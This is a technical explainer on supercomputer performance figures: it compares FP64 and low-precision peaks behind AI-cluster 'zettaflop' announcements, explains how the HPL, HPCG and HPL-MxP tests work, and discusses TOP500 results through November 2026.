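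Most of that lead disappears when both machines are compared at the same type of rate. The 67 teraflops is the H100's matrix rate, but El Capitan's listed peak appears to use the slower vector rate. Colossus has 6.7 exaflops to El Capitan's 5.4 at matrix rates, and 3.4 to 2.7 at vector rates, a lead of about 25 percent in both cases.

Neither figure predicts an HPL score. *Colossus versus El Capitan* explains that the matrices shrink during an HPL run and that each step has to wait for the one before. Towards the end, network delays limit the speed. The machine also has to run for hours without crashing and produce a correct answer. A company may have chips with plenty of FLOPS but a network unsuited to the test, or may see no reason to spend time on a ranking.

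Colossus later grew to more than 200,000 chips, according to Buntz. If the new ones were all H100s or H200s, its FP64 peak would be about 13 exaflops. (The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100; AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* quotes 66.9 teraflops for it.)

A cluster of newer AI chips would look far weaker on this basis, because chip makers have cut back FP64 circuitry. The table uses each chip's peak without sparsity and assumes 100,000 chips per cluster.

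| Chip | FP64 peak of 100,000 (exaflops) | 16-bit peak of 100,000 (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 6.7 | 99 |
| Nvidia B200 | 3.7 | 225 |
| Nvidia B300 | 0.125 | 225 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3.3 | 400 |
| AMD MI455X | 0.5 | 503 |

If xAI replaced 100,000 H100s with B300s, the cluster's 16-bit peak would more than double, but its FP64 peak would fall by 98 percent, to about a twentieth of LineShine's. A comparison based on FP64 would make the upgraded cluster look far slower, even though it would be much faster for training.

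### Zettaflop announcements

The largest announced figures are in FP4 and include structured sparsity, which doubles the B200's FP4 peak and adds a third to the B300's. Companies often omit both the precision and the use of sparsity. Readers can usually work out the basis by dividing the total by the number of chips and matching the result to a figure on the chip's data sheet.

Oracle, which rents out computing capacity, announced its first "zettascale" cluster in September 2024. Nvidia said the cluster would have up to 131,072 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) and 2.4 zettaflops of "peak AI compute". A B200 on an eight-chip board has an FP4 peak of 9 petaflops, or 18 with sparsity. At 18 petaflops each, 131,072 chips total 2.36 zettaflops, so the announced figure is almost certainly sparse FP4, rounded up.

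In October 2025 Oracle (2025) announced a successor, Zettascale10, with up to 800,000 Nvidia chips and 16 zettaflops. It called this peak performance but did not give the number format. heise online's *Zettascale10* identified the figure as the sum of the chips' FP4 peaks, at 20 petaflops each, and Briefly's *Oracle aims to bring another 18 zettaFLOPS online in 2H 2026* specified sparse FP4. In its headline, Oracle also promised ten times the zettaflops, without giving a baseline. The announced peak is 6.7 times that of Oracle's 2024 cluster, with 6.1 times as many chips.

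Later that month, Nvidia (2025) announced two machines for the US Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory. Solstice was to have 100,000 Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000, with a combined 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* described the format as almost certainly something like FP4 or FP8. It must be FP4, because the total comes to 20 petaflops per chip and no Blackwell chip exceeds about 10 in FP8, even with sparsity.

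Dividing a Blackwell chip's sparse FP4 figure by eight gives its 16-bit peak without sparsity. This works for both the B200 and the B300, although the steps differ. The faster versions of both chips have a sparse FP4 peak of 20 petaflops. Without sparsity, the B200's FP4 peak is 10 petaflops, and its 16-bit peak is a quarter of that, or 2.5 petaflops. The B300's FP4 peak without sparsity is 15 petaflops, and its 16-bit peak is a sixth of that, which is also 2.5 petaflops.

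The table shows the announcements on that basis, in exaflops, along with El Capitan and Colossus. The FP64 column uses matrix rates. It lists a B200 figure followed by a B300 figure where the company did not say which Blackwell chip it would use.

| Machine | Chips | Announced figure | Basis of that figure | 16-bit peak | FP64 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 45,000 | 1.809 | FP64, measured | 44 | 5.5 |
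| Google Ironwood pod (2025) | 9,216 | 42.5 | FP8 peak | 21 | none listed |
| Colossus, first 100,000 chips | 100,000 | – | – | 99 | 6.7 |
| Oracle's first zettascale cluster (2024) | 131,072 | 2,400 | FP4 peak with sparsity | 295 | 4.8 |
| Solstice and Equinox (2025) | 110,000 | 2,200 | FP4 peak with sparsity | 275 | 4.4 or 0.15 |
| Oracle Zettascale10 (2025) | 800,000 | 16,000 | FP4 peak with sparsity | 2,000 | 32 or 1.1 |

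The announced figure for Solstice and Equinox is about 1,200 times El Capitan's, but their 16-bit peak is about six times El Capitan's. That is still a large lead, and HotHardware was right to expect Solstice to beat El Capitan at AI work. The announced ratio of Solstice and Equinox to the Ironwood pod falls from 52 to 13.

The FP64 column is much less certain. heise online calculated that Zettascale10 would reach 32 exaflops in FP64 with perfect scaling, or 40 teraflops per chip, which is the B200's rate. That would make it the world's fastest machine by a wide margin. But TechRadar's *Oracle claims to have the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud* matched Oracle's figure to the B300. Both chips have 20 petaflops of sparse FP4, so the announced total fits either. 800,000 B300s would have an FP64 peak of about 1.1 exaflops, less than half of LineShine's.

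The same uncertainty matters more for Solstice, since Argonne is a scientific laboratory. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* compared the 2,200 exaflops with Frontier, the American supercomputer ranked third on the TOP500 list, and concluded that the new cluster would be more powerful. It would be for AI, but for simulations in FP64, the pair would have about twice Frontier's listed peak of 2.055 exaflops if Nvidia supplied B200s and less than a tenth of it if Nvidia supplied B300s. HotHardware noted that Nvidia had not said which chip it would supply.

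### Whether a machine has to run something

None of these announced peaks was measured in a run. Nvidia and Oracle published all three Blackwell figures before the full machines existed. The 16 zettaflops figure is the most that a customer could order, not the peak of one installation. heise online reported that the largest site in the scheme, in Abilene, Texas, would eventually have 450,000 chips. At 2.5 petaflops each, those chips would have a 16-bit peak of about 1,100 exaflops. Oracle stated in a disclaimer that the announcement was not a commitment to deliver anything.

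The technology writer Doug Eadline objected to this practice in AIwire's *AI Exascale*, when only Frontier and Aurora, another American supercomputer, had passed an exaflop on HPL. He argued that a machine had to "earn the exa", but that a company could now claim exaflops by adding up figures from data sheets. He also thought it made no sense to call the result "AI exaflops" when nobody had run any AI to get it.

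One of Eadline's examples was a planned machine with 4,608 Blackwell chips and an announced 90 exaflops, which is roughly 4,608 × 20 petaflops. He took the 20 petaflops for a rate without sparsity, but for the B200 it includes sparsity. The machine's 16-bit peak would be about 11.5 exaflops. It is twice as fast as an Ironwood pod by announced figures but about half as fast by 16-bit peak. Eadline missed a factor of two even though he was checking the numbers, which is a good argument for making companies state the basis themselves.

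Eadline also applied the method to the world's smartphones. He assumed 7.2 billion phones at about ten teraflops each in FP32 and arrived at a zettaflop, though his numbers multiply to 72 zettaflops. The total doesn't account for the fact that the phones could never work together on one problem. A real cluster is a far better machine than a collection of phones because it has a fast network, but its peak would be the same with a very slow one.

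He proposed that a company use the word "exascale" only if it names the hardware and program it used to measure the speed, and states the precision. A sum of data-sheet figures would not qualify, but could be called "theoretical peak" at a stated precision.

These conditions are looser than Eadline's starting definition, under which "exascale" means only a sustained exaflop in FP64, but they are more useful. An FP64 run on a cluster of B300s would mostly measure circuits that Nvidia has nearly removed, and would be a poor guide to how fast the cluster trains a model. Buyers of AI capacity need to know how much of the peak speed a cluster reaches given the limits of its network and memory, and a measured FP8 or 16-bit speed would show this.

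Some machines have met both conditions. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) reported that JUPITER Booster, a German supercomputer built with Nvidia chips, reached 1.000 exaflops on HPL. It also came fourth on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision test. Commercial owners can run such tests too, if they choose. CHIE-4, a system at the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank, came fifth on HPL-MxP with 3.3 exaflops, according to TOP500's *El Capitan retains 1 as JUPITER becomes Europe’s first exascale system* (2025).

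Few of the largest AI clusters appear on the TOP500 list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* shows that the only Nvidia-based machines in the top ten in June 2026 were JUPITER Booster, Microsoft's Eagle and the Swiss system Alps. The top ten was the same in November, and the full list had only 27 new systems, the lowest turnover in its history, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Oracle had scheduled Zettascale10 for the second half of 2026.

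## HPL and HPCG: double-precision tests on dense and sparse problems

To get on the TOP500 list, a machine must solve a large system of linear equations in FP64 and pass a check on the answer. The test began as a table in the 1979 users' guide to Linpack, a library of linear-algebra programs. The table listed how long each of 23 computers took to solve 100 equations. High Performance Linpack (HPL), a later version, solves the same kind of problem at any size and divides the work among many processors.

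HPL's equations are dense, meaning every unknown appears in every equation. TOP500 also publishes results for High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), whose equations are sparse. LineShine's HPL score is 100 times its HPCG score.

### How an HPL run works

The problem is *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is an *n*-by-*n* matrix, *b* is a column of *n* known numbers and *x* holds the *n* unknowns. Whoever runs the test chooses *n*.

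1. *Generate.* Each processor fills its share of *A* and *b* with random numbers. The program deals out blocks of the matrix in a repeating pattern, so that every processor still has work when only part of the matrix remains.
2. *Factor.* The program turns *A* into the product of two triangular matrices, *L* and *U*. *L* has only zeros above its diagonal and *U* only zeros below. The program works through a block of columns at a time, typically a few hundred. It eliminates those unknowns, sends the results across the machine, updates the rest of the matrix and starts again on the smaller matrix that is left.
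3. *Solve.* The last row of *U* contains a single unknown. Its value goes into the row above, which then also has one unknown, and so on up to the top.
4. *Check.* The program generates *A* again, because the factors have overwritten it, and calculates how far *Ax* is from *b*. This difference is the residual.

The clock runs during the factoring and the solving, and almost all of the time goes on factoring.

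Factoring also needs a precaution called pivoting. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to solve these two equations:

0.0001*x* + *y* = 1
*x* + *y* = 2

Suppose a computer that rounds to three significant digits has to solve 0.0001*x* + *y* = 1 and *x* + *y* = 2. The correct answer is very close to *x* = 1, *y* = 1. If the computer eliminates *x* by subtracting 10,000 times the first equation from the second, it gets -9,999*y* = -9,998, which rounds to -10,000*y* = -10,000, so *y* = 1. Putting this into the first equation gives *x* = 0, which is wrong. If the computer swaps the equations first, it subtracts only 0.0001 times one from the other and gets *x* = 1 and *y* = 1. To avoid such errors, HPL searches each column for the largest remaining entry and swaps that row into place. The search adds little arithmetic but a lot of waiting, because the processors that share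 a column have to compare their entries before any of them can continue.

The check in step 4 compares the residual with the rounding error that FP64 should produce. HPL calculates

‖*Ax* - *b*‖ / (ε × (‖*A*‖ × ‖*x*‖ + ‖*b*‖) × *n*)

where ε is about 1.1 × 10^-16, the relative error of one FP64 rounding, and the double bars measure the size of a matrix or column. The standard setting accepts a result below 16. A pass shows that *x* exactly solves some system very close to the original. It does not show that every digit of *x* is right, because some systems magnify tiny changes in the inputs.

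### The credited operations and the rules

When *m* rows and columns of the matrix remain, eliminating one more unknown takes a multiplication and a subtraction for each of about *m*² entries, or about 2*m*² operations. Adding this up from *m* = *n* down to 1 gives about (2/3)*n*³. HPL uses this total, plus a small term in *n*², as the operation count for every run and divides it by the run time to get FLOPS.

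To keep that count meaningful, TOP500 requires FP64 arithmetic throughout. This excludes both solving in low precision and then refining the answer, as the separate HPL-MxP test does, and emulating double precision on low-precision hardware. TOP500 also forbids methods that need fewer operations, such as Strassen's, which multiplies two 2 × 2 arrangements of blocks with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applied three times, to blocks within blocks, Strassen's method removes a third of the multiplications. A run that used it but still took credit for (2/3)*n*³ operations would get a score higher than the hardware's actual speed.

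Within these limits, owners can rewrite the program for their hardware, choose the block size, try many values of *n* and submit the best result.

For a linear system with *n* = 20 million, the matrix has 4 × 10^14 entries of 8 bytes each, or 3.2 petabytes. Factoring it takes (2/3) × (2 × 10^7)³ = 5.3 × 10^21 operations, or about 89 minutes at one exaflop. Doubling *n* would take four times the memory and eight times as long, nearly 12 hours.

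The TOP500 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026) includes *n* for each machine's run, so the run's duration can be calculated from *n* and the score.

| Machine | *n* (millions) | Matrix (petabytes) | HPL score (exaflops) | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 37.6 | 11.3 | 2.198 | 4.5 hours |
| Aurora | 28.8 | 6.6 | 1.012 | 4.4 hours |
| El Capitan | 24.8 | 4.9 | 1.809 | 1.6 hours |
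| Fugaku (Japan) | 21.3 | 3.6 | 0.442 | 4.0 hours |
| Eagle | 11.8 | 1.1 | 0.561 | 33 minutes |

LineShine's matrix took up about 87 percent of the machine's memory, which Dongarra puts at roughly 13 petabytes. At the listed power of 42.2 megawatts, the run used about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity.

### Why HPL gets close to peak

HPL performs many operations on each number it fetches from memory. If it eliminates 512 columns at once, it reads each entry in the rest of the matrix, updates it with 512 multiplications and 512 subtractions, and writes it back. That makes 1,024 operations for 16 bytes of memory traffic, or 64 per byte. LineShine's LX2 chip needs only about 15 operations per byte, or 120 per FP64 number, to keep its arithmetic units busy.

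The figure of 15 assumes that the numbers come from the fast memory in the chip's own package. LineShine has only about 1.5 petabytes of that memory, so most of the 11.3-petabyte matrix had to sit in slower memory outside the package. The slower memory is tolerable because the numbers are reused heavily, which lets the chip work on one set of blocks while it fetches the next. Dongarra describes a dedicated engine on the LX2 for moving data between the two kinds of memory.

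Larger matrices also help, because the arithmetic grows with *n*³ but the data only with *n*², so the machine spends a smaller share of the run waiting. The first half of the columns accounts for seven-eighths of the work and the last tenth for only a thousandth. The late stages of a run, when the remaining matrix is too small to occupy every chip, therefore slow it down less than one might expect.

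The ten leading machines reach between 51 percent (Aurora) and 82 percent (Fugaku and JUPITER Booster) of their listed peak on HPL. Machine size explains some of these differences, because more chips mean more messages and more waiting for the slowest part. Three machines on the June 2026 list use the same MI300A chips and the same type of network, and have the same listed peak per core. Tuolumne, a smaller version of El Capitan, reached 72 percent with about 4,600 chips. HPC7, owned by the Italian energy company Eni, reached 66 percent with about 13,700 chips, and El Capitan reached 64 percent with 45,000.

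Other differences come from the listed peak. Frontier reached 66 percent of its listed peak, and HPC6, an older Eni machine, reached 79 percent. Meuer and colleagues describe the two machines' processors in identical terms, and the HPL scores per core differ by only 2 percent. But Frontier's listed peak per core is 17 percent higher, perhaps because it assumes a faster clock. With Frontier's peak per core, HPC6 would have reached 67 percent, so the difference in listed peaks accounts for nearly the whole gap.

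JUPITER Booster's 82 percent also depends on which peak is used. Its core count corresponds to 23,536 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, so each chip averaged 42.5 teraflops on HPL. The chips' vector units can do only 34 teraflops, so the run must have used the matrix units, which have a data-sheet peak of 67. The 82 percent is relative to the listed peak, which works out at 52 teraflops per chip. Relative to the data-sheet peak, it would be about 63 percent. El Capitan's 64 percent is apparently a share of the slower vector rate.

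A high share of peak can therefore mean either an efficient machine or a low listed peak. Shares are safest to compare between machines with the same chip and the same listed peak per chip. The HPL and HPCG scores do not have this problem because they are calculated without the listed peak.

### How HPCG works

HPCG solves the kind of system that arises when a program simulates heat or pressure on a three-dimensional grid. Each grid point has one equation, which involves only the point itself and its 26 nearest neighbours:

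26 × (value at the point) - (sum of the values at the neighbours) = a known number

Each row of the matrix therefore has at most 27 nonzero entries, however large the grid is. A grid with 400 points along each side has 64 million equations. Storing only the nonzero entries takes about 21 gigabytes, which fits in the fast memory of one LX2. Storing the zeros as well would take 33 petabytes, two and a half times LineShine's total memory.

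Factoring would fill in many of the zeros, so HPCG uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess instead. Each pass does the following:

1. Multiply the matrix by a column of numbers, to find out how a step in the current direction would change the error.
2. Calculate how far to step, and take the step. This requires a sum over every point on the grid, and so a contribution from every chip in the machine.
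3. Run a quick approximate solver, which sweeps through the grid points and also works on coarser versions of the grid, to find a better direction for the next pass.

HPCG's rules, like HPL's, limit which operations count toward the FLOPS figure. A programmer can reorder the grid points to suit the hardware, but this can make the method converge more slowly. If the tuned program needs extra passes to match the accuracy of the reference version, the figure is calculated with the time for those passes included but their operations left out.

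### The memory limit

Each time the chip multiplies the sparse matrix by a vector, it fetches each nonzero entry and uses it once. The entry takes up 8 bytes, and a 4-byte index gives its column. For those 12 bytes, the chip does one multiplication and one addition.

With a memory bandwidth of about 4 terabytes a second, an LX2 can fetch about 333 billion matrix entries a second and do two operations on each, for a total of 0.67 teraflops, or 1.1 percent of the chip's peak of 60.3. On the grid of 64 million points, reading the matrix once would take 5.2 milliseconds, while the chip could do the arithmetic in 0.06 milliseconds. An LX2 with ten times as many arithmetic units would have a far higher peak but almost the same HPCG score.

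The estimate for all 45,360 chips is 30 petaflops. LineShine's measured score is 22 petaflops, or 73 percent of that. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the traffic for the columns of numbers and the time spent on the network, but it shows that 0.8 percent of peak is a good result on this problem.

The same calculation gives El Capitan a limit of about 40 petaflops, higher than LineShine's, because each MI300A has 5.3 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. El Capitan scored 17.4 petaflops, 44 percent of that limit. One likely reason is that the approximate solver updates each point using neighbours it has just updated, so few points can be updated at once. Graphics chips need many thousands of simultaneous operations to use their full memory bandwidth. LineShine has ordinary processor cores, which are better suited to sequential work.

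### The November 2026 results

OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026) shows that the top ten had the same HPL scores in November as in June. The HPCG scores of the top two, which Ma reported, are also from November. The highest newcomer, South Korea's Hangang, ranked 12th on HPL and eighth on HPCG, according to 翁's *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026). The other HPCG scores below are from June, when TOP500 listed seven machines with scores above Hangang's, so its eighth place is what one would expect if none of those scores had changed.

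| HPL rank | Machine | HPL (petaflops) | Share of listed peak | HPCG (petaflops) | Share of listed peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine | 2,198 | 80% | 22.00 | 0.80% |
| 2 | El Capitan | 1,809 | 64% | 17.41 | 0.62% |
| 3 | Frontier | 1,353 | 66% | 14.05 | 0.68% |
| 4 | Aurora | 1,012 | 51% | 5.61 | 0.28% |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | 1,000 | 82% | none by June | – |
| 6 | HPC7 | 572 | 66% | 5.95 | 0.69% |
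| 7 | Eagle | 561 | 66% | not in top ten | – |
| 8 | HPC6 | 478 | 79% | not in top ten | – |
| 9 | Fugaku | 442 | 82% | 16.00 | 2.98% |
| 10 | Alps | 435 | 76% | 3.67 | 0.64% |
| 11 | LUMI (Finland) | 380 | 71% | 4.59 | 0.86% |
| 12 | Hangang | 343 | – | 4.29 | – |

### Fugaku's high rank on HPCG

Fugaku, which dates from 2020, ranked ninth on HPL but third on HPCG in June 2026. It scored a fifth as high as LineShine on HPL and nearly three-quarters as high on HPCG. In November 2025 it was still second on HPCG, behind El Capitan.

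Fugaku's designers paired modest arithmetic speed with very fast memory. Each of its 158,976 processors has a peak of about 3.4 teraflops and a memory speed of about 1 terabyte a second, so it can fetch 0.3 bytes for every operation at peak. El Capitan can fetch 0.085 bytes and LineShine 0.066. Fugaku's ratio is roughly four times theirs, which accounts for most of its lead in the last column of the table.

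The comparison also suggests that supercomputers' energy efficiency has improved much more on HPL than on HPCG. El Capitan and Fugaku both draw about 30 megawatts during an HPL run, but El Capitan does 4.1 times as much arithmetic per watt. Assuming that HPCG draws about the same power as HPL, El Capitan does only about 10 percent more HPCG arithmetic per watt than Fugaku, and LineShine does slightly less than Fugaku. For programs limited by memory speed, LineShine, the newest leader, may be no more energy-efficient than Fugaku, which is six years older.

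A similar shift has happened among Nvidia's chips. CHIE-4, SoftBank's B200 machine, ranked 21st on HPL in June with 135 petaflops, less than a third of Alps's score. On HPCG it scored 3.76 petaflops, narrowly beating Alps. The B200 has a lower FP64 peak than the H100-generation chips in Alps but about twice their memory speed.

### Why HPC7 beats Aurora

HPC7 has 56 percent of Aurora's HPL score but beats it on HPCG by 6 percent. Aurora's HPCG score, 5.61 petaflops, has not changed since it was first posted in May 2024, when Intel said the run had used only 39 percent of the machine. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Aurora's memory or network is poor. TOP500's HPCG table lists Aurora's full core count beside the score because the table repeats the core counts from the HPL list.

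If HPCG performance grew in proportion to the number of nodes, all of Aurora would reach about 14 petaflops, close to Frontier's score. This estimate is optimistic because sums over the whole grid take longer on a larger machine, but even half the expected gain would put Aurora well ahead of HPC7. The published ranking of Aurora and HPC7 is therefore weak evidence of which would run a sparse problem faster.

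Alps and Hangang are a similar case. Both use Nvidia's GH200 chip in the same model of cabinet, but Hangang scores 21 percent lower than Alps on HPL and 17 percent higher on HPCG. Newer software, a version of the chip with faster memory or a run on only part of Alps could each explain this, and the published scores are not enough to tell which. Owners compete for places on the HPL list and tune their runs accordingly, but they seem to put less effort into HPCG.

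### The dispute over HPL

Few scientific programs resemble HPL. Weather, fluid-flow and structural models mostly solve sparse systems or update the points of a grid, with little reuse of each number. When Michael Heroux and Jack Dongarra proposed HPCG in 2013, they argued that HPL scores no longer closely tracked the performance of many applications, and that designing a machine to score well on HPL could lead to choices that were wrong for its real work. Dongarra himself had helped write the Linpack guide and found the TOP500 list. In his report on LineShine, he expects people to judge future machines by "useful scientific throughput, not simply peak FLOP/s".

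In Dongarra's comparison table, Sunway TaihuLight, the last Chinese machine to lead the list before LineShine, reaches 74 percent of its peak on HPL but only 0.3 percent on HPCG, a tenth of Fugaku's share. HPL ranked it as the fastest computer in the world, but a climate scientist could learn very little from that rank about how it would run a climate model.

HPL's defenders point first to its long record. The TOP500 list has used a dense FP64 system since 1993, so scores from the 1990s can be compared with scores from 2026. Replacing the test would end that series. This is a good reason to keep running HPL, but not to treat its ranking as a measure of scientific usefulness.

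A stronger argument for HPL is that its rules are fixed. The operation count depends only on the problem size *n*, the residual shows whether the answer is acceptable, and the owner cannot choose an easier kind of problem. All 500 machines on the TOP500 list have an HPL score, and the entry threshold in November was 2.857 petaflops. But TOP500 noted in June that no HPCG result had yet been submitted for JUPITER Booster, the world's fifth-fastest machine.

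HPL also tests whether a machine works reliably under heavy load. LineShine's run kept 45,360 chips busy for four and a half hours, used nearly all of the machine's memory and drew 42 megawatts. A faulty chip, a weak network link or inadequate cooling can slow such a run, stop it or make its answer wrong. Operators use HPL to find these faults before scientists get access, and it is useful for this even if no application resembles it. But HPL depends much less on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so a machine can do well on it and still run sparse problems slowly.

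The HPL and HPCG rankings also agree more than the argument suggests. LineShine and El Capitan come first and second on both. Among the ten machines with the highest HPCG scores, the rank correlation between the tests is about 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Machines with more chips tend to do better on any test. This explains much of the agreement, so the agreement does not help a buyer choose between two designs that cost the same.

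HPCG also has weaknesses as a substitute for HPL. It mainly measures memory speed, which simpler tests can measure too, and many real programs reuse data more than it does. Matsuoka gives the example of a grid simulation that has no matrix to fetch, so it does three times as many operations per byte as HPCG's matrix multiplication. On an LX2 it could reach about 2 teraflops, or 3 percent of peak. Some programmers also rearrange grid updates into small matrix multiplications. Dongarra reports that this has kept LineShine's matrix units more than 40 percent busy, although the rearrangement usually adds redundant operations, so the useful share is lower. Electronic-structure calculations for materials can spend much of their time on dense matrices, and HPL is a better guide for those.

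A scientist who knows how many operations a program does per byte of memory traffic can estimate its speed better than either ranking can. The estimate is that number multiplied by the machine's memory bandwidth, or the machine's peak FLOPS if that is lower. On LineShine, the two are equal at about 15 operations per byte. Below that, memory bandwidth limits the program's speed, so a higher peak would not make it faster.

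## HPL-MxP: the mixed-precision test

In HPL-MxP, as in HPL, a machine solves a large dense system of linear equations to FP64 accuracy, but the program can do almost all the work in a shorter format and then correct the answer. Aurora's HPL-MxP run solved a system with twice as many unknowns as its HPL run did, in 30 percent less time.

The test, originally called HPL-AI, dates from 2019, according to OLCF, the computing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that runs Frontier. The organisers set the problem, and supercomputer owners can write their own program to solve it or tune one from a chip maker.

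### How a run works

1. *Generate.* The program fills the matrix *A* and the column *b* with random numbers, using a generator that makes the diagonal entries large enough to avoid pivoting.
2. *Factor in low precision.* The program scales the numbers to fit a short format, then calculates the triangular factors *L* and *U*. In the example given in HPL-MxP's *Rules*, it factors each block of columns in FP32. It then updates the rest of the matrix by multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding up the products in FP32. These updates make up nearly all of the arithmetic, and matrix units do them very fast.
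3. *Solve roughly.* *L* and *U* give a first answer with only a few correct digits.
4. *Refine.* The program calculates in FP64 how far the answer misses *b*, and reuses *L* and *U* to find a correction. An iterative method called GMRES (generalized minimal residual) controls the repetitions. A run that needs more than 50 iterations is invalid.
5. *Check.* The program calculates the same scaled error as HPL, which has to be below 16.

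The rough factors affect how quickly the corrections converge, but they do not limit the accuracy of the final answer, which depends on calculating the remaining error precisely.

### Iterative refinement by hand

Suppose a computer has to solve 3*x* + *y* = 5 and *x* + 3*y* = 7. The exact answer is *x* = 1, *y* = 2. The computer keeps only two significant digits in the factors but uses full precision for everything else.

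To eliminate *x* from the second equation, it subtracts the first multiplied by 1/3, which it stores as 0.33. The coefficient of *y* becomes 3 - 0.33 = 2.67, which it stores as 2.7. The right-hand side becomes 7 - 0.33 × 5 = 5.35. So *y* = 5.35 / 2.7 = 1.9815, and the first equation gives *x* = (5 - 1.9815) / 3 = 1.0062.

The computer now puts these values into the original equations. The first comes to 5, as it should, but the second comes to 6.9506 instead of 7, a residual of 0.0494. To find the correction, the computer reuses the factors it already has. It adds 0.0494 / 2.7 = 0.0183 to *y* and subtracts a third of that, 0.0061, from *x*.

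| Stage | *x* | *y* | Residual of the second equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough answer | 1.0062 | 1.9815 | 0.049 |
| After one correction | 1.000076 | 1.999771 | 0.00061 |
| After two corrections | 1.00000094 | 1.9999972 | 0.0000075 |

Each correction makes the error 81 times smaller, so about eight of them would reach FP64's 16 digits. The residual must be computed in high precision, because rounding 6.9506 to two digits gives 7.0, which would make the residual zero and leave nothing to correct.

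This simple form of refinement adds each correction at full length. GMRES instead combines the directions of all the corrections so far in the way that leaves the smallest residual. Here it would make the first correction 1/80 longer and reach the exact answer in one step. A system with millions of unknowns has errors in many directions, so it takes more steps, but Dongarra and Luszczek expect only a handful.

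### A matrix that needs no pivoting

In the 2024 version of the rules, each diagonal entry of the matrix equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This makes elimination safe without searching for large entries and swapping rows, but it can also make the problem too easy.

Aurora's run had 57.7 million unknowns. In a matrix of that size with random off-diagonal entries between -1 and 1, each diagonal entry would be about 29 million. The largest number FP16 can represent is 65,504, so the program would have to scale the matrix down. If it scaled the diagonal to 1, the other entries would be at most 0.000000035, and FP16 would round most of them to zero.

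A sample result in SCC25's *HPL-MXP rules and validation*, a guide for a student supercomputing contest, shows how simple the answer can be. The system has 258,048 unknowns, and the largest number in the solution is 0.0000078. If the matrix follows the 2024 rule and its off-diagonal entries are between -1 and 1, a typical diagonal entry is about 129,000. Dividing 1 by that gives about 0.0000078, without using the rest of the matrix.

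Dongarra and Luszczek consider a similar generator, which multiplies the diagonal by *n*, suitable for debugging but not for official results, partly because it makes the solution easy to predict. In their own tests, on random matrices with up to 46,340 rows, the largest entry that pivoting selected stayed below about √*n*. They therefore suggest scaling the diagonal by √*n*, about 7,600 for a matrix of Aurora's size. Some scaling is necessary because, with neither scaling nor pivoting, the errors in their tests grew by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

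An existing generator produces matrices that are hard for GMRES to solve without the factors *L* and *U*. On larger matrices, GMRES needed more than 700 iterations. The limit is 50, so a program cannot pass by skipping the factorization.

### How the score is calculated

HPL-MxP credits every run with (2/3)*n*³ + (3/2)*n*² operations, the same count as HPL. Factoring the matrix accounts for (2/3)*n*³ - (1/2)*n*², and solving with the factors accounts for the other 2*n*². The count does not depend on which number formats the program uses or how many refinement steps it takes. The score is this count divided by the total time, which includes scaling and refinement but not the final check.

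At one exaflop, HPL's method takes 89 minutes to solve a system with 20 million unknowns. A machine that solves it in nine minutes scores about 10 exaflops on HPL-MxP, even if it does almost all of the work in BF16. To finish in the same time by HPL's method, it would have to run at that speed in FP64.

Dongarra and Luszczek write that HPL-MxP results are "not the traditional flop/s", because the operations differ from stage to stage. They use "Exa-OP" for some results, but TOP500 publishes the scores in exaflop/s, the same unit it uses for HPL.

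The score is still close to a real operation rate. As in HPL, the rules exclude methods that need fewer operations. On a large run, the machine does roughly as many operations as the formula assumes, but most of them are 16-bit.

Refinement adds very little arithmetic to a large run. Each GMRES iteration takes about 4*n*² operations, and at Aurora's problem size, factoring the matrix takes nearly ten million times as many. In a small run, though, refinement can take most of the time, because it does few operations on each number it reads and so is limited by memory speed. SCC25's sample run on eight chips factored its matrix at 2,494 teraflops but scored only 435 teraflops overall, because work outside the factorization took about 83 percent of the time.

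Larger machines avoid most of this penalty. If the matrix fills the same amount of memory on each chip, the time for each refinement step stays roughly constant apart from network delays, while the factoring time grows with *n*.

### A run on Aurora

*HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings for both of Aurora's record runs. The matrix sizes, operation counts and run lengths below follow from those settings and the scores.

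| | HPL | HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 9,234 | 9,500 |
| Formats | FP64 | BF16, FP32 and FP64 |
| Unknowns (*n*) | 28.8 million | 57.7 million |
| Size of the matrix | 6.6 petabytes | 6.7 petabytes |
| Columns per block | 384 | 1,536 |
| Credited operations | 1.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Length of run | 4.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Score | 1.012 exaflops | 11.64 exaflops |

A BF16 number takes a quarter of the space of an FP64 number, so a matrix with twice as many rows and columns fits in nearly the same amount of memory. Solving the larger system takes eight times as many operations. The larger blocks also let the machine do more arithmetic on each number it fetches.

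The factorization has 37,561 steps, one for each block of 1,536 columns. Aurora's CPUs factor a block in low precision and send the results across the network. Its GPUs then update the rest of the matrix, using BF16 for the inputs and FP32 for the totals. The program overlaps data transfers with arithmetic to avoid idle time. The speed stays high for much of the run, then gradually falls as the remaining matrix shrinks and communication takes more of the time. At the end, the CPUs refine the answer in FP64.

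Some of HPL-MxP's gain over HPL comes from avoiding row swaps rather than from using shorter numbers. Late in Aurora's HPL run, these swaps took longer than any other step. Goto and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately because they had too little time on the full machine for controlled tests.

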